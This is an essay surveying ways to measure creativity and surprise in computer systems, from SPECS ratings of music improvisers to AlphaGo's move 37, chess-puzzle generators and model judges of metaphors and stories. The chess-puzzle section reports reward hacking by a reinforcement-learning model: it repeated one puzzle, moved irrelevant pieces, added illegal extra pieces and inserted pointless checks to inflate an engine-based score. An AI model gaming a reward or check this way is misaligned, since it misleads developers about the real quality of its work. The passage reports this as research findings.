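The wording of the questionnaire may also have affected the weights. After the main questions, Jordanous asked respondents to add any important words that the questionnaire had not mentioned. It had already mentioned originality and novelty, but not communication between players, which probably favoured Social Interaction over Originality. This can't be the whole explanation, since the questionnaire had also mentioned skill and knowledge, and Domain Competence still did well.

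The ratings come from too few people for significance tests, and the judges sometimes disagreed sharply. GAmprovising's three judges gave it weighted averages of 2.4, 4.1 and 0.8. One thought it was very good at being surprising, while another dismissed its output as worthless randomness. The judge who gave it 4.1 also rated GenJam, which averaged at least 4.5 from every judge, but named GAmprovising the more creative of the two. Either the components left out something this judge cared about, or the weights didn't match the judge's priorities.

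Agency and spontaneity were especially difficult to rate. GenJam averaged about 6 out of 10 for Intention and Emotional Involvement, although the judges felt the intention came from the human musician playing with it. Two judges thought GAmprovising could wait for moments of inspiration, while the third considered spontaneity irrelevant to it. Voyager did well on spontaneity, but the judges attributed this to something like conscious decisions rather than subconscious processing. The judges inferred all this from papers and demonstrations, so their ratings are better evidence of perceived agency and spontaneity than of what happened inside the programs.

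Jordanous also had a stake in the result, because she wrote GAmprovising and conducted the interviews. GAmprovising came last, so there is little sign that her involvement helped it.

### A profile or a total

Jordanous compared SPECS with Ritchie's criteria, Colton's tripod and a survey of 111 people. Most of the methods ranked GenJam first and GAmprovising last, but they disagreed about the other two programs. The agreement gives some support to the top and bottom of the ranking. It also means that researchers who only want a ranking could probably use a simpler method than evaluating fourteen components.

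Several survey participants asked for a definition of creativity, and some admitted that they had judged how good the programs were instead of how creative. Jordanous concluded that opinions varied too much to be treated as the correct answer when checking other methods. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about standardised metrics for current models, noting that judgements of creativity depend on what the observer knows and likes.

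SPECS doesn't emphasize the total score, which Jordanous considers unnecessary and possibly misleading, because the aim is to help researchers understand and improve their programs. GAmprovising, for instance, could gain up to 11.4 points on Social Interaction but only 1.0 on General Intellect, so its programmer would know to start with Social Interaction. The judges' comments are even more useful because they explain what was missing.

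Comparing Impro-Visor with GAmprovising gives a good reason to prefer the profile to the total. Their totals differ by only 0.1, but their strengths differ. Before weighting, Impro-Visor did particularly well on Value, where it slightly beat GenJam, while GAmprovising's best component was Originality. One judge said Impro-Visor had some value even though it played "mostly cliched licks". A musician looking for a practice partner and one looking for unfamiliar ideas would want different programs, and the totals would not help either choose.

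Multiplying the ratings, as Simonton does, would not give a better total than adding them, because a zero on any one of the fourteen components, even one as minor as General Intellect, would make the total zero. Reporting the components separately avoids choosing between adding and multiplying.

A profile takes more effort to produce and read. In *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, Jordanous (2014) asked people who had built the music programs to assess SPECS and four alternatives, without naming the methods. Biles ranked SPECS first, and Bob Keller of Impro-Visor (not Bill Keller, who helped derive the components) ranked it second, behind Ritchie's criteria. Lewis assessed only two of the methods. Biles and Lewis both found the SPECS results extremely useful, but one worried about how long it would take to learn the components. Three assessors are too few to settle which method is best,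 though they were well placed to judge whether the feedback was accurate.

### SPECS and newer systems

Later researchers have used the procedure without the fourteen components. *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing* (2019) follows SPECS in defining creativity first in general and then for poetry, but takes its definition from a model by Colton and colleagues. That model includes framing, in which the program explains its work in ordinary language, for example how it wrote a poem. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that researchers can also drop some components or add others specific to their field. This makes SPECS easy to adapt, but two evaluations that follow it may measure different things.

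Rating a large language model on all fourteen components would be harder than rating GenJam. GenJam's judges could learn from a short paper that the program assembles phrases from a database, and who decides which phrases are good. Judges of a language model could learn much less from a description of its design and training about why it produced a particular line or whether it had evaluated another. They would probably have to rely more on the output, so their ratings for intention and spontaneity would be even less certain.

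### Moruzzi's four parameters

Moruzzi (2020), in *Measuring creativity*, proposes a much shorter list, which leaves out the quality of the product and applies to people, animals and machines:

C ∝ N + D + V + E

N is naivety, or how little the agent knew about the situation beforehand. D measures how new the ideas the agent connects are, and how far apart, relative to its own knowledge. V is the agent's ability to evaluate its work and decide when to stop. E is efficiency, which is higher when the agent uses less time, money or effort. Moruzzi suggests that people could score each parameter from 1 to 10 and optionally weight them, but discusses the examples without scoring them.

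One example is August Kekulé, the chemist who reported working out that benzene molecules are rings after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Snakes and molecules are far apart, so D is high. Kekulé was an expert in chemistry but had no experience of ring-shaped molecules, which gives him some naivety, and he recognised the answer without help. Efficiency is harder to judge because it depends on whether we count his years of earlier work on chemical structure.

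The evaluation parameter is probably the most useful for testing machines. Moruzzi illustrates it with Gaut's example of a chimpanzee whose trainer takes the paper away when the painting looks good, because the animal would otherwise keep adding paint until it had made a mess. The trainer decides when the painting is finished, and we can check whether a program or its user makes that decision. Jordanous's judges also questioned whether Voyager and Impro-Visor could recognise that they had produced a result.

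Moruzzi's parameters cover something like personal novelty, spontaneity and part of agency, but they leave out usefulness and the observer's surprise. V depends only on whether the agent decides for itself when to stop, whatever the quality of the work. A beginner who quickly joined two unrelated ideas and declared the work finished could therefore score well on all four parameters, even if the result were nonsense.

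Naivety also seems to reward ignorance, whereas the improvisers in Jordanous's study gave Domain Competence 12.5% of the weight. Moruzzi accepts that expertise matters, but under the formula, someone who had studied a problem for twenty years would get less credit for solving it than a newcomer who found the same solution in the same way. It would make more sense to ask, as Kronfeldner does, whether the solver's existing knowledge was enough to produce the idea than to ask how much the solver knew.

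Moruzzi's machine example is a Creative Adversarial Network, a pair of neural networks that generates images after training on 81,449 paintings in 25 styles. One network makes images and the other classifies them by style and by whether they look like art. Training pushes the first network towards images that pass as art but fit no known style. Moruzzi credits the system with evaluating its own work, because the feedback comes from inside it, but considers it not very naive because it can't go beyond the domain of paintings.

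The programmers chose both the paintings and the goal, so the network's autonomy is open to doubt. Moruzzi responds by counting the programmers as part of the creative system. This would allow a higher score for autonomy, and possibly for naivety, but would not show how much of the agency belongs to the network.

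## Move 37 and machine-made chess puzzles: calculating surprise

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in a 1950 paper that machines often took him by surprise, because he rarely did enough calculation to know what to expect, or did it too hastily. He argued that people who think a machine can't surprise them assume that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately sees everything that follows from it.

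Turing was right that a program can follow its instructions exactly and still produce something its programmer did not foresee. This doesn't fully answer Lovelace's objection, because a long multiplication can surprise someone who guessed badly at the answer, and nobody would say that the calculator originated anything. Surprise depends on what an observer expected, so calculating it requires expressing those expectations as numbers, and such a number exists for one famous move in the board game Go.

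### The move and its probability

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Human players traditionally avoided that line so early, because playing there lets the opponent secure too much territory along the side.

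According to Envisioning's *move 37*, professional commentators first assumed that the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match log in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) mentions several creative moves that surprised the commentators. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine for calculating probabilities, but changed his mind when he saw the move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said.

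Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo some months earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that the program had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move. The figure comes from AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that DeepMind first trained on expert games. It is an estimate rather than a count, since no collection contains ten thousand games that reached this position.

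AlphaGo's search considered both how likely a person was to play each move and how likely the move was to lead to a win. It estimated the chance of winning using a second network and simulated games. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that this estimate must have been very high for move 37 to outweigh the very low probability of a person playing it.

### Surprisal

The simplest measure of surprise uses only the probability of the event:

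Surprisal = −log₂ p

A fair coin landing heads has a probability of 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit. Move 37 has a surprisal of −log₂(1/10,000), or 13.3 bits, so it is slightly more surprising than 13 heads in a row.

A terrible move can get the same surprisal score. Professionals also almost never place a stone in the extreme corner of the board at this stage, and doing so might have the same one-in-ten-thousand probability. The score therefore doesn't show whether an improbable move is a blunder or an inspiration, which is what the commentators were trying to work out.

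### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure how much an event changes what the observer believes. The observer starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each (the prior), and updates these after seeing the event (the posterior). Surprise is the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

S = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Suppose a commentator is 99% sure that move 37 is a mistake and gives a 1% chance that it is strong. After the next few moves, the two possibilities look equally likely. The surprise is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01), or −0.49 + 2.82, which is 2.33 bits. If the commentator ended up 99% sure that the move was strong, it would be 6.50 bits. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow".

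The measure is not symmetrical. Going from 50:50 to 99:1 gives only 0.92 bits, so losing a firm belief counts as more surprising than acquiring one.

Bayesian surprise and surprisal differ most clearly for random noise. If a screen has 100 pixels and each is black or white at random, every pattern has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and a surprisal of 100 bits. But a viewer who already knows that the screen shows noise learns nothing from the next pattern, so its Bayesian surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi make the same point about randomly coloured pixels, which quickly stop being surprising even though each frame is new.

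They tested the idea by tracking the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. A computer model calculated the surprise at each place on the screen, and 72% of the viewers' gaze shifts went to places with above-average surprise. The figure rose to 84% for places that four viewers looked at simultaneously. This is good evidence about attention, but the model calculated surprise only from low-level features such as colour, orientation and motion. The experiment doesn't show that the formula would predict what surprises someone reading a poem.

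To use the formula for a creative work, a tester would have to list the observer's hypotheses and assign a number to each. This is difficult even for move 37. Lee said that he had changed his mind about what kind of thing AlphaGo was, and a calculation that included only hypotheses about the position on the board would have left out that change.

### Simonton's later formula

A later version of Simonton's 2012 formula says how to calculate each of its three terms:

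c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the initial probability that the maker would produce the idea, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the maker already knew about its usefulness. Simonton calls 1 − p originality and 1 − v surprise. An idea with p = 0.1 and u = 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, if the maker knew little about whether it would work (v = 0.1). If the maker was nearly certain it would work (v = 0.9), it scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081. Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores zero, even for someone who rarely does it, because they already know that the formula works.

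The names are slightly confusing. Simonton's formula also includes the probability that determines surprisal, but as part of originality, where it has much less effect. When p falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, surprisal rises from 3.3 to 13.3 bits, while 1 − p rises only from 0.9 to 0.9999. The term 1 − v, like the surprise term in the 2012 formula, is closer to spontaneity than to an observer's surprise.

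Another problem in applying the formula to move 37 is when to measure v. Before AlphaGo searched, it had only the policy network's low probability for the move and little information about whether it would work. By the time it played the stone, its search had rated the move highly. If u is 0.9 and p is 1 in 10,000, the score is 0.81 with v at 0.1 and 0.09 with v at 0.9. A similar question came up in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, where one commenter asked whether extensive search made the move less creative and another replied that it made the move more probable, "which is why it found it". A human player who thinks for ten minutes before moving would present the same problem.

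### Different from the past, or different from the trend

Surprise is worth measuring separately from novelty only if the two can differ. Mary Lou Maher, Douglas Fisher, Katherine Brady and Kazjon Grace have worked on this problem in design, where products have attributes that a computer can compare.

In *Using AI to Evaluate Creative Designs*, Maher and Fisher (2012) compared six Apple laptops with the Bloom, a laptop that students at Stanford and Aalto universities had designed for easy recycling. They described each laptop by 13 attributes, including processor speed, screen size and whether the keyboard comes off. They used an algorithm to sort the laptops into two groups and measured each laptop's novelty as its distance from the average of its group. The Bloom's distance was 1.8, and the Apple laptops' distances ranged from 0.03 to 0.18.

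To measure value, they used a different list of attributes, including price, weight and disassembly time, which was 2 minutes for the Bloom and 45 for the others. The Bloom's distance was 2.167, compared with at most 0.0524 for an Apple laptop. Distance has no direction, as Maher and Fisher acknowledge, so a laptop that took 88 minutes to dismantle would be just as far from the rest on this attribute. The removable keyboard and trackpad also appear in both lists, so novelty and value partly measure the same thing.

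The Bloom counted as surprising because it was different enough to form a group of its own when the algorithm looked for three groups. But the algorithm used the same distances as before, so this is a test for a large amount of novelty. The choice of attributes also helped the Bloom. The researchers already knew about the Bloom when they added an attribute for whether a laptop's keyboard comes off, which nobody would have thought to record before any laptop had a detachable one.

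A year later, Maher, Brady and Fisher proposed a better distinction in *Computational Models of Surprise in Evaluating Creative Design*. Novelty is distance from existing designs, while surprise is distance from the designs an observer would expect next. To see how these can differ, suppose the standard laptop weighed 3.0 kg in the first year, then 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4, so the trend predicts 2.2 kg in the fifth.

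| Laptop released in year 5 | Distance from nearest past laptop | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 kg | 0.2 kg | 0 kg |
| 3.0 kg | 0 kg | 0.8 kg |

The lighter laptop is new but expected. The heavier one repeats an old weight, yet it would surprise anyone who had followed the market.

Maher and colleagues calculated surprise for 572 cars made between 1878 and 2009. They fitted a straight line to each attribute over time and looked for cars far from the line. The Ferrari 250LM, for instance, had a surprisingly high top speed for 1964. At first they fitted the lines to the whole period, but this lets later cars affect the expectation for an earlier one. A car that started a trend would look less surprising because others had copied it. So they also tried using only earlier cars, and then only those from the previous ten years, to imitate an observer with a limited memory.

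Maher and colleagues distinguish rarity from surprise. They describe a traffic-forecasting system that flags any event with a probability below 2%, or a surprisal of more than 5.6 bits. They object that rare events recur, and that people who remember the first one may not find the next surprising. Their own method has a similar weakness, since a design that breaks a straight-line trend may fit a curve well. They had not yet checked their results against human judgements of surprise.

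### Rewarding a model for counter-intuitive puzzles

Researchers can calculate expectations in chess without a historical trend. In a typical puzzle, the solver sees a position and must find the only good move. The best puzzles have solutions that look wrong at first, such as giving away a queen. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to invent such positions.

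They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how counter-intuitive a solution is. The engine searches a few moves ahead, then further, and its choice of best move may change. The critical depth is the depth at which it first selects its final choice. If a shallow search misses the solution and a deep one finds it, a person relying on intuition will probably miss it too. This is close to Turing's explanation that machines surprised him because he, like the shallow search, hadn't calculated enough.

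Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, write the formula out in full:

Counter-intuitiveness = 0.8 × (critical depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of captured piece / 9)

Piece values run from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. Captures lower the score, presumably because players look at them first. A solution must score at least 0.1, so a move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish first finds it at depth 7 or beyond, while one that takes a queen must first be found at depth 13 or beyond.

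To choose the weights, Feng and colleagues collected 60 positions that they considered counter-intuitive and 65 that they did not, and looked for a score that ranked the first group above the second. They tuned the weights on 84 positions and tested them on the other 41. The formula got an average precision of 0.74 on the test positions, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Critical depth alone also got 0.74, but the size of the difference between Stockfish's shallow and deep evaluations of the best move got only 0.32. So the useful signal was how deep the engine had to search to find the move, rather than how much its evaluation of the move improved. With only 41 test positions, though, the exact figures are not very reliable.

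The team trained several models on about 4.4 million puzzles from the website Lichess. They then trained one of them, a transformer, further with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that are rewarded. A position earned 1 point if it had a single clearly best move and passed the test for counter-intuitiveness, 0 if it was legal but failed either test, and −2 if it was illegal.

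With this reward alone, the model soon earned nearly the maximum reward by producing the same puzzle over and over. A stronger bonus for variety led to boards crowded with pieces. The researchers then required each position to differ from earlier ones, but the model moved irrelevant pieces around and kept the same solution, so they had to check that the solutions differed as well. In another run, more than 30% of the puzzles had extra pieces, such as a third black knight. Withdrawing the reward for these puzzles cut the share to about 5%.

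Some positions exploited the way Stockfish searches. If the losing side can give a series of pointless checks, the engine has to search further before it reaches the important moves, which raises the critical depth. A person may see at once that the checks don't matter. The team's published puzzle booklet has a separate section for positions that are hard for engines, many of which have a lot of pieces on the board.

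After the team added its safeguards, the share of generated positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22% to 2.5%. Among the Lichess puzzles, 2.1% passed both, even though Lichess had already selected them for having a single solution. The share of generated positions with a single solution stayed at around 20% during training, so nearly all the improvement came from more positions passing the test for counter-intuitiveness. About one in eight of the single-solution positions must have passed it by the end, up from about one in a hundred.

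Feng and colleagues measured novelty as roughly the number of pieces that must change to turn a position into the nearest Lichess puzzle. Among the four models trained without reinforcement learning, the one whose positions were closest to existing puzzles had the second-highest rate of counter-intuitive solutions. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that novelty and counter-intuitiveness can rank systems differently.

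Reinforcement learning does not always produce more surprising puzzles. Selkee and colleagues trained a different kind of model that lets users request a theme, such as a sacrifice. In one run, the share of single-solution positions that were counter-intuitive rose from 0.93% to 2.23%. In the other, where they also specified the best move in advance, the share fell to 0.36%, although many more positions had a single solution. Their reward gave some credit to any varied position with a single solution and the right theme, even if the solution was obvious.

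### What chess experts thought

Eight strong players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. All forty puzzles had already passed the tests for a single solution and counter-intuitiveness.

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Reinforcement learning, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
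| Booklet, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |

The booklet puzzles came from several of the team's methods. Experienced players picked the best from the 50 highest-scoring positions for each theme. These puzzles beat the ones from books on creativity, fun and counter-intuitiveness, but the automatically chosen puzzles did not. The booklet's lead on counter-intuitiveness was only 0.07, with standard deviations of about 0.2. It seems the formula was good at finding candidates, but people were still better at choosing among them.

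The formula probably measures difficulty as well as surprise. On a sample of Lichess puzzles, its scores correlated at 0.34 with how hard players found a puzzle, but barely correlated with how much they liked it.

The team also sent the booklet to three well-known chess authors, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* that all three admired one puzzle in particular. White begins by leaving both rooks where Black can take them, then brings the queen back to the corner of the board, from which it starts an unstoppable attack. Avni said the first move was not one a player would consider first. Sadler found the queen's route typical of an engine and hard for people to spot.

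The reviewers rarely agreed on their other favourites. Sadler liked a puzzle that combined two familiar ideas in a way he had never seen, but said he loses interest when pieces are clearly misplaced. Levitt thought the endgame positions were not yet good enough to win prizes. They also found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic. Their praise is not fully independent, because the researchers had asked them to pick favourites and had used books by Avni and Levitt as a source of themes and counter-intuitive positions, so it partly confirms that the system had picked up their taste.

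### Whose expectations count

Someone who knows nothing about Go might consider every empty point equally likely for the next stone. About 325 points were empty before move 37, so any move would have a surprisal of 8.3 bits for this person. AlphaGo's policy network estimated the probability that a professional would play move 37 at about one in ten thousand, a surprisal of 13.3 bits. The move was more surprising to the expert than to the beginner because only the expert had a reason to expect something else. AlphaGo selected the move after its search, and a professional who has since studied the game would presumably give it a much higher probability.

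A tester therefore has to decide whose surprise to measure, what that observer has already seen, and how long they get to think. For cars, Maher and colleagues partly decided this by choosing a memory of ten years, and they note that an older person might react differently from a younger one. For chess puzzles, Feng and colleagues used a shallow Stockfish search as a stand-in for human intuition, which is why pointless checks could raise the score. They suggest that later work could use Maia, a chess program that imitates human players. The puzzles rated as surprising would probably differ between a version of Maia that played like a beginner and one that played like a grandmaster.

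## Metaphors, stories and unfinished music: whether judges separate surprise from novelty

Calculating surprise requires numbers for what an observer expected, and nobody has these for most metaphors or stories. Researchers therefore usually ask a person or a language model how surprising a work is, often right after asking how novel it is. The question about surprise adds information only if its answers sometimes differ from the answers about novelty.

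### Two questions about a metaphor

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for four bad experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or watching the worst film they had ever seen. About half were native English speakers. Some wrote without AI, some received suggested metaphors from GPT-4o, and some wrote their own metaphor and got help only with explaining it.

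The main result was that writers who received suggested metaphors produced a less varied set of metaphors than those who worked alone. Help with the explanation made no clear difference to their variety. The researchers also had three language models imitate the writers, using descriptions of the writers' real backgrounds. At the models' default settings, every simulated set was less varied than every human one.

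A separate group of 351 native speakers rated the human metaphors without knowing whether AI had helped. Each person rated 24 metaphors on four sliders from 0 to 100. The first slider was labelled "How novel or original is this metaphor?", with a note that a novel metaphor is "unexpected" and avoids clichés. The second was for how surprising the metaphor was, with the prompt "Does it catch you off guard in a meaningful way?" The other two were for how well the metaphor fitted the experience and how well the explanation worked.

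Dong and Yakura averaged novelty and surprise into one score, with a Spearman–Brown reliability of 0.86. This statistic estimates how consistent the average of two ratings is, and it depends only on the correlation r between them:

Reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Solving for r gives 0.86 / (2 − 0.86), or about 0.75. r² is about 0.57, so novelty ratings account for about 57% of the variation in surprise ratings and leave about 43% unexplained.

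Some of that 43% may be a real difference between novelty and surprise, and some is noise from people placing a slider carelessly. If people's answers to each question correlated at 0.75 with their own answers on another day, we would correct for the noise by dividing the observed correlation by 0.75. The result would be 1.0, meaning the two questions measure the same thing. If people's answers correlated at 0.9 instead, the corrected correlation would be 0.84, and about 30% of the variation in surprise would be unrelated to novelty. Without repeated ratings, we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

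The other two questions asked how well the metaphor fit and how well it was explained. Their reliability was 0.87, which implies a correlation of 0.77, slightly higher than for novelty and surprise. Yet a writer could clearly do well on one and badly on the other, so a correlation of about 0.75 may just result from the same person answering two related questions in a row.

Averaging the novelty and surprise ratings also hides whether AI affected them differently. Suggested metaphors raised the combined score by 4.8 points for native speakers and made no clear difference for the others. The increase could have come from either rating or both. Dong and Yakura have published their data, so other researchers could check.

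### Unfinished music

Salamanca, Gómez-Marín and Jordà (2023), in *The Dynamic Creativity of Proto-artifacts in Generative Computational Co-creation*, asked 43 people to act as music producers choosing pieces for an album. The participants listened to twenty one-minute pieces of ambient electronic music, without being told that a program had composed them. They rated each piece on six-point scales for surprise, value to the album and novelty. Two of the pieces were repeats, and the researchers discarded the answers of three people who rated the repeats very inconsistently.

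The average rating was 4.12 for value, 3.86 for surprise and 3.72 for novelty. Value differed significantly from both of the others in pairwise comparisons that followed an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would explain. Novelty and surprise did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.119). Salamanca and colleagues cautiously concluded that value and novelty are enough for judging unfinished work.

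Equal averages don't show that two questions measure the same thing. If one piece gets 5 for novelty and 2 for surprise, and another gets 2 for novelty and 5 for surprise, both questions average 3.5 but rank the pieces in opposite orders. Questions with different averages can also rank the pieces identically, as they would if every piece scored exactly one point higher for value than for novelty. The researchers needed to check whether the same pieces scored high on both questions.

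The scale labels could also have affected the averages. The top of the novelty scale was "a revolutionary piece", which few people would call a minute of ambient music, while the top of the surprise scale was only "completely surprising".

Even if a better analysis gave the same answer, that answer might not apply to finished work. Music often surprises listeners by setting up a pattern and then breaking it, and a one-minute fragment has little time to do either. In a story, the twist may not come until the last page. The participants were also judging what each piece might become, which required more imagination than judging a completed album.

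Salamanca and colleagues acknowledge that the unfinished state of the music may have made novelty and surprise harder to tell apart. They also cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2021) that separated responses to novelty and surprise in recordings of brain activity. Novelty was related more to memory and surprise more to prediction. People may therefore respond to the two differently even if their ratings don't show it.

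### Scoring surprise in a benchmark

The 2025 benchmark in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* measures surprise in two quite different ways, depending on the task.

For trivia questions and programming problems, the model being tested gives a confidence level for each answer. Its surprise score is 1 minus its average confidence in the answers that turn out to be correct, so a model with an average confidence of 0.8 gets 0.2. This measures how unsure the model is of its answers, not what an observer expected. An underconfident model with an ordinary answer would score higher than a confident model with an ingenious one. As written, the formula also gives the maximum surprise score when every answer is wrong, because the average confidence is then zero.

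A model judge scores stories and solutions to practical problems, such as cleaning up feathers without a vacuum cleaner, from 0 to 5 each for usefulness, originality and surprise. The instructions for judging stories mention "unexpected ideas" under originality and "strikingly innovative elements" under surprise, so the two definitions overlap.

The published scores for 13 models on the text tasks show whether surprise and originality rank the models differently. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

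| Task | Source of the surprise score | Rank correlation with originality |
|---|---|---|
| Practical problems | Model judge | 0.98 |
| Stories | Model judge | 0.77 |
| Trivia questions | Model's own confidence | 0.31 |
| Programming | Model's own confidence | 0.26 |

The surprise score is almost entirely redundant on practical problems. It is less redundant on stories, but there the surprise ranking is nearly the same as the usefulness ranking, with a correlation of 0.97. GPT-4o, for example, came seventh for originality, ninth for usefulness and eleventh for surprise. The judge's surprise scores may reflect the general quality of a story. The low correlations for trivia and programming are not good evidence that surprise is distinct, because the surprise scores on those tasks measure confidence.

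To check the judge, the researchers also asked more than ten people to rate answers. They published examples but no overall figure for agreement. In each of three pairs of answers, the people and the judge agreed on which was more surprising, but each pair set an answer from a weaker model against one from a stronger model. Their scores could still be far apart, as with one story that the judge rated 3.6 for surprise and the people rated 2.0.

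### How well model judges agree with people

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* reports a more thorough check, in which 115 people gave 441 evaluations of 200 short stories. Half the stories came from an online writing forum and half were written by five language models. The wording of the questions separates novelty from surprise better than in the metaphor study. The novelty question is about whether the core idea is fresh, and the surprise question is mainly about whether the story takes an unexpected turn.

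Readers' ratings of overall creativity correlated with their ratings on all ten other dimensions, and surprise was among the six with the strongest correlations. Surprise was also the only dimension on which the human stories averaged higher than the AI stories (3.20 to 3.07). On novelty, the AI stories averaged higher (3.18 to 3.03). Neither difference is statistically significant, so this is only a hint that readers were separating surprise from novelty.

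The model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, seems to have rated creativity on a different basis. Its creativity scores did not correlate with its surprise scores and were most closely related to elaboration, or how detailed a story was. On the human stories, its surprise ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the readers' ratings, compared with 0.31 for elaboration. It gave these stories an average of 4.77 out of 5 for surprise, which left little room to distinguish between them. It even gave slightly lower surprise scores to stories whose wording was harder for it to predict.

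Each story had only about two readers, so the human averages are noisy, which lowers every correlation. But this noise can't fully explain the result for surprise, because the same readers also rated elaboration. The study used only one judge, and newer models may do better.

Agreement about overall creativity is usually better than this, though far from perfect. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models and three trained people rate 1,103 ideas. The models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the people's. For the metaphors, Dong and Yakura found that model judges correlated at only 0.31 to 0.38 with people but at 0.68 to 0.87 with each other, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right. Two of the three model judges also strongly favoured metaphors written with AI suggestions,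 unlike the human raters.

Model judges are better at comparing systems than at comparing individual works. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 test with 1,056 stories and six criteria, including surprise. The models ranked the story-writing systems much as people did, but their agreement with people on single stories was moderate to weak. So a benchmark could rank systems in roughly the right order even if its judge can't tell which of two stories is more surprising.

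### One dimension or two

Some researchers treat surprise as part of novelty. Lyu and colleagues list it as one of eight novelty standards, along with rarity, repurposing and others. They grouped the standards by meaning and did not test whether their ratings correlate. When they asked the six models how much each standard matters for creativity, surprise scored lowest of the eight, at 4.59 out of 7, and "paradigm shift" scored highest, at 6.77. These models, at least, did not treat surprise as a synonym for novelty.

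Surprise is arguably redundant with novelty. People who rate a metaphor as novel usually rate it as surprising too, and when a model judged systems on practical problems, its rankings for novelty and surprise were almost identical. In *Estimating Image Creativity*, Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026) trained a program to predict how creative people would find an image from scores for novelty, surprise and emotional arousal. Novelty contributed most to the prediction in ablation tests, which remove parts of a model to see how much they matter. But the researchers defined an image's novelty by how likely someone would be to see it in the real world. That is close to measuring what an observer expects, so some of the contribution attributed to novelty may have come from surprise.

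The other possibility is that the questions don't isolate surprise. The metaphor study defined a novel metaphor as an unexpected one, which almost guarantees a high correlation between novelty and surprise. Questions about surprise often include usefulness too. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reproduces a scoring guide for the Alternative Uses Task that gives top marks for surprise to uses that violate expectations and spark interest, such as using a belt as an oven mitt, provided they aren't pointless or impossible. This may be why surprise followed usefulness so closely in the benchmark's story scores.

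Asking for several scores at once can also make them more alike. In the study of 200 stories, the researchers first had the model judge score all eleven dimensions together. Those scores were so strongly correlated that the researchers switched to asking about each dimension in a fresh conversation. The human readers still rated all eleven together, and the raters of metaphors and music also scored all their dimensions together, though they had fewer.

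The choice of works also affects how closely novelty and surprise are correlated. Most metaphors that nobody has used before are probably also unexpected, so ratings of the two qualities can rise together even if judges see them as different. For the chess puzzles, researchers calculated novelty and counter-intuitiveness separately, and four models ranked differently on the two measures.

The second explanation seems more likely, mainly because the questions overlap so much. Under either explanation, a tester who uses these questions on ordinary metaphors or stories will learn little from a separate surprise score.

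### An experiment that could decide

A better test would use some works that are novel but predictable and others that are familiar but unexpected. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026) give examples of both in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*. A keyboard with its letters in a new order is novel, but they argue that it surprises nobody because people know that letters can be rearranged. *The Magnificent Seven* moves *Seven Samurai* from feudal Japan to the American West but keeps a similar plot. An example of the second kind replaces the last word of "To be frank, I'd have to change my personality" with "name", which turns the sentence into a joke. These examples illustrate Yang and Tuzhilin's assumption that novelty and surprise are separable, but researchers would still have to test whether people rate them that way.

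Short stories would work well, because a researcher can change the premise and the ending independently.

| | Most readers guess the ending | Few readers guess the ending |
|---|---|---|
| **New premise** | A town collects taxes in memories, and a man who owes too much forgets his daughter. | The man pays with a memory of his daughter, and the tax collector turns up at her birthday party. |
| **Familiar premise** | Two rival bakers fall in love and open a shop together. | Two rival bakers fall in love, and then one of them wakes up and finds it was a dream. |

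The dream ending is important because almost everyone has seen it before, but few would expect it in a story about bakers.

One group would read each story without its ending and write down how they thought it would end. The share who guessed correctly would measure how predictable the ending was. A second group would say whether they had come across the premise and the ending before. The researchers could then sort the stories without asking anyone to use the words "novel" or "surprising".

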